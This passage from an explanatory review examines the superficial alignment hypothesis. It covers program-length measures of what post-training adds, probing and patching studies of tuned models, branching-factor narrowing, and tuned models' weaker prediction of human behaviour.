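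Part of the dispute arises because researchers define "superficial" differently. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) points out that studies such as LIMA and URIAL show only that simple methods work to a certain degree. It defines superficial knowledge as whatever a model can gain by retraining only its last layer, which turns the network's internal values into logits. By that definition, reasoning tasks need more than superficial knowledge.

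Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, proposed a more general measure in February 2026. They ask how long a computer program has to be to reach a given score on a task, if it can use the model's weights for free:

C(T, δ | θ) = length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on task T, given weights θ

A program that solves 90 percent of school maths problems would presumably be very long without a model, because it would have to handle ordinary language as well as arithmetic, but it might be short if it could use a good model. According to the hypothesis, a pretrained model lets short programs do many tasks that would otherwise need long ones.

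A program can adapt the model in several ways:

- With a prompt, the program stores instructions or example answers and places them before each question.
- With a small dataset, it stores training examples, tunes the model on them when it starts, and then answers the questions.
- With an adapter, it stores a small set of extra weights, trained beforehand, and adds them to the model.

The model helps to compress any stored text. A token to which it assigns probability p takes up about −log₂ p bits, so a token with a probability of 50 percent takes one bit and one with 0.1 percent takes about ten. Text that the model predicts well therefore adds little to the program's length. Python and its standard machine-learning libraries don't count toward that length, and neither does the work of finding a good prompt or training the adapter.

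This puts seemingly unrelated methods on one scale. It also separates the hypothesis from the idea that tuning is unnecessary, because a program that tunes the model on a few examples supports the hypothesis if it is short enough. Proxy-tuning would do badly on this scale because its two 7-billion-parameter models take up about 28 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight. Its success is therefore poor evidence that tuning adds little information.

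### What short programs can do

Vergara-Browne and colleagues used three open models, SmolLM3 with 3 billion parameters and two versions of Olmo 3 with 7 and 32 billion. Without adaptation, the pretrained models solved between 2.6 and 29.6 percent of GSM8K's maths problems. A program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, raised Olmo 3 32B to 72.2 percent. The shortest programs were mostly prompts. If this one was too, the Python script took up about 3,700 of its bits and left about 650 for the prompt itself. A program of 151 kilobytes reached 78.4 percent, and much longer ones did hardly any better.

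In English-to-French translation, a 3,992-bit program raised Olmo 3 7B from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation. Instruction following took more information, and the models needed slightly more than 1.25 megabytes to reach their best scores on IFEval, which automatically checks requirements such as word limits.

Prompts generally worked best for very short programs, datasets for medium ones and adapters for long ones. Retraining only the last layer produced programs that were neither short nor accurate, so its failure on reasoning tasks doesn't show that those tasks need a lot of new information.

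The team also compared models before and after post-training. With Olmo 3 7B, pretraining raised the best maths score that any program could achieve from 1.1 to 67.6 percent, but reaching that score took a program of about 0.6 megabytes. The pretrained SmolLM3 needed a program of 6.2 gigabytes to reach its best maths score. After post-training, scores hardly changed once the program was longer than about 10,000 bits, or 1.25 kilobytes. According to the paper's conclusion, strong performance then requires less than a kilobyte.

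The figure of 6.2 gigabytes probably overstates what SmolLM3 needed. At 16 bits per weight, that is the size of the whole model, so the program must have replaced all of its weights. The maths dataset compresses to about 4 megabytes, so a program that stored the data and repeated the training should reach a similar score at less than a thousandth of the length. All the published lengths are upper limits, because nobody can prove that a shorter program doesn't exist.

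### How both sides can be partly right

The measure depends on the target score δ, and much of the disagreement comes from choosing different targets. A few hundred bytes of information are enough to get Olmo 3 32B most of the way to its best maths score, which is consistent with LIMA and URIAL. Gaining the last few points takes far more information, which matches the continuing gains that Raghavendra and colleagues found.

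Post-training shortened the programs and also raised SmolLM3's best score, from 58.4 to 82.8 percent in maths and from 49.6 to 70.5 percent on IFEval. No program in the study brought the pretrained model up to the higher scores, so the critics can reasonably call this an added ability. However, the post-training data for both SmolLM3 and Olmo 3 included the training sets for these benchmarks, so part of the improvement may be specific to the benchmarks.

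Lambert's point about computing costs is also consistent with short programs, because the measure ignores the computing needed to find them. A company might spend 100,000 processor-hours on a change that a small file could describe, and those hours matter more to a developer than the size of the file.

The definition has a weakness as a scientific claim. Vergara-Browne and colleagues set no limit for how short a program must be or how high it must score, because they see no principled way to choose one. They also can't measure how long a program would have to be without the model. A supporter and a critic could therefore agree on how much information a given accuracy requires and still disagree about whether "superficial" applies.

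### What tuning changes inside the model

*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, November 2026) examined whether tuning changes the information inside a model or how the model turns that information into an answer, which program length doesn't show. The study covers six base models with 4 to 12 billion parameters and their tuned versions.

In one task, models had to decide whether a human or an AI wrote a German text. Laubrock trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the models' internal activations. The probes distinguished the two kinds of text well, so the models contained the necessary information. But the models mostly failed to use it in their answers, and often rated human texts as more AI-like than AI texts. Tuning made the answers worse on average, by enough that a model at chance level would rate a random AI text as more AI-like than a random human one in about 40 percent of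 cases instead of 50.

Tuning helped on another task, judging whether negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" were true. Probes found the correct answer almost perfectly in every model, but several base models answered badly until they were post-trained.

Laubrock combined parts of the base and tuned models to find where these changes took place. In model stitching, one version supplies the lower layers and the other supplies the upper layers. In activation patching, the researcher runs one version but replaces its internal values at selected words with those from the other version. If the replacement carries over the tuned model's behaviour, the change lies in those values.

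From about halfway through the network, the values at the question after the text carried over the change, while those at the text itself didn't. This fits the hypothesis, since tuning mainly altered how the model used its representation of the text. But the weights responsible for the change in authorship judgments were in the early layers, and those responsible for the change on negated statements were in the middle layers. In one of four models, the representation of the negated statement also contributed strongly at earlier layers. Laubrock considers the results largely consistent with the hypothesis about the representation of the text, but not with the idea that tuning affects only the last stages of processing.

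Training can easily change this use of information. Laubrock tuned OLMo 2 7B on 20,000 ordinary conversations, with and without about 2,000 correctly labelled judgments of who had written a news text. The added examples improved the model's judgments of newspaper articles and textbook summaries but reversed its judgments of chat messages, because the rule it learned from the examples was wrong for that kind of text.

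The German texts are private, and one set contained only 103 passages from 14 articles. The statements are public, so other researchers can repeat the tests that use them. In both tasks the model chooses between two answers, so the results don't show whether tuning works the same way when a model writes a long answer.

### A narrower range of continuations

Tuning also reduces the number of ways a model is likely to continue a text. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured this with the branching factor:

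branching factor = exp(average entropy per token)

It gives the effective number of plausible next tokens. If four tokens are equally likely at every step, the number is 4. If three tokens have probabilities of 67, 24 and 9 percent, it is about 2.3.

Tuned models had branching factors two to five times lower than their base models. The difference was largest at the start of an answer, where tuning could reduce the branching factor from 12 to 1.2. The branching factor fell as the text went on in both base and tuned models, even when the prompt consisted of random characters. When the researchers replaced the text so far with random tokens, the branching factor jumped and then declined again. Models therefore become more predictable as they continue their own text, which helps to explain why base and tuned models agreed more towards the end of an answer in the 2023 token comparison.

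The team then repeated the nudging experiment with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model, using the tuned 8-billion-parameter model as its guide. Most of the guide's words came early, and they reduced the base model's branching factor much as tuning does. Yang and colleagues suggest that tuning steers a model towards opening words such as "Sure", which lead into narrow paths already in the base model.

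A low branching factor doesn't necessarily mean good output, since a base model stuck repeating a sentence also has one. When Fei and colleagues used the same two Llama 3 models for nudging, the combination did worse on GSM8K than the guide alone. A few words can make a base model's branching factor as low as a tuned model's without making its answers as accurate.

Narrowing does have a practical benefit. Yang and colleagues tested models on the science and maths questions in MMLU, with five worked examples in the prompt. They compared cautious sampling, at a temperature of 0.6 and without the least likely tokens, with unrestricted sampling at a temperature of 1:

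| Model | Cautious sampling | Unrestricted sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, base | 78.0% | 63.5% |
| Llama 3 70B, tuned | 78.5% | 75.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 54.0% | 37.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, tuned | 63.0% | 50.5% |

With examples and cautious sampling, the large base model was almost as accurate as the tuned one. Tuning mainly made the large model less sensitive to poor settings. It raised the smaller model's accuracy by nine points even under good conditions, but the tuned smaller model still lost a fifth of its accuracy with unrestricted sampling.

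Supervised fine-tuning and preference training both contribute to the narrowing, but which contributes more differs between the two OLMo 2 models. In story writing, supervised fine-tuning reduced the branching factor of the 7-billion-parameter model by 42.3 percent and preference training reduced it by 20.5 percent. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the reductions were 14.9 percent from supervised fine-tuning and 25.6 percent from preference training.

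The lost variety isn't always useful. Lake and colleagues found that Llama 2's base model usually answered a controversial question with a short yes or no, while the chat model gave a much longer answer presenting both sides. When a base answer contained information missing from the chat answer, GPT-4 mostly rated it unhelpful. One long answer could therefore cover much of what was useful in several short ones. For stories or lists of ideas, a user may still want several different answers. Yang's doctoral dissertation, *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), describes a method that switches between a base model and its tuned version from token to token, to combine the base model's variety with the tuned model's quality.

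### Predicting what people do

*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) reports that tuned models are also worse at predicting human behaviour. Its dataset, Psych-201, contains transcripts of psychological experiments with 208,021 participants and almost 26 million responses. In one experiment, people see compounds such as "seaplane" and "bunkpunk" and press a key to show whether each is an English word. The researchers gave models the transcript up to each response and measured the probability the models assigned to the person's actual response.

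In the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families, the base model predicted people better than its tuned version in almost every comparison. Its average advantage was small, at 0.11 standard deviations over instruction tuning and 0.14 over reasoning training. But the advantage grew across generations of Qwen, from 0.02 for instruction-tuned Qwen2 models to 0.16 for Qwen3.5, even as the base models also improved.

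Narrowing can't be the only cause, because tuning also changed which response the models ranked first. Binz and colleagues found that the top-ranked response matched the human one less often after tuning. If tuning had only raised the probability of each model's existing top-ranked response, the match rate would have stayed the same. A change of answer format doesn't easily explain the drop, because the transcripts and the possible responses stayed the same.

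The gap was widest in experiments on language and reasoning. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models pick up common human errors from ordinary text, and that training for correct answers removes them. This often improves an assistant, but it gives researchers who want to simulate study participants a reason to use the base model or to tune for a different goal. Centaur, a model tuned on human responses from some of these experiments, became better at predicting people even on tasks that weren't in its training data, with an average effect of 0.28.
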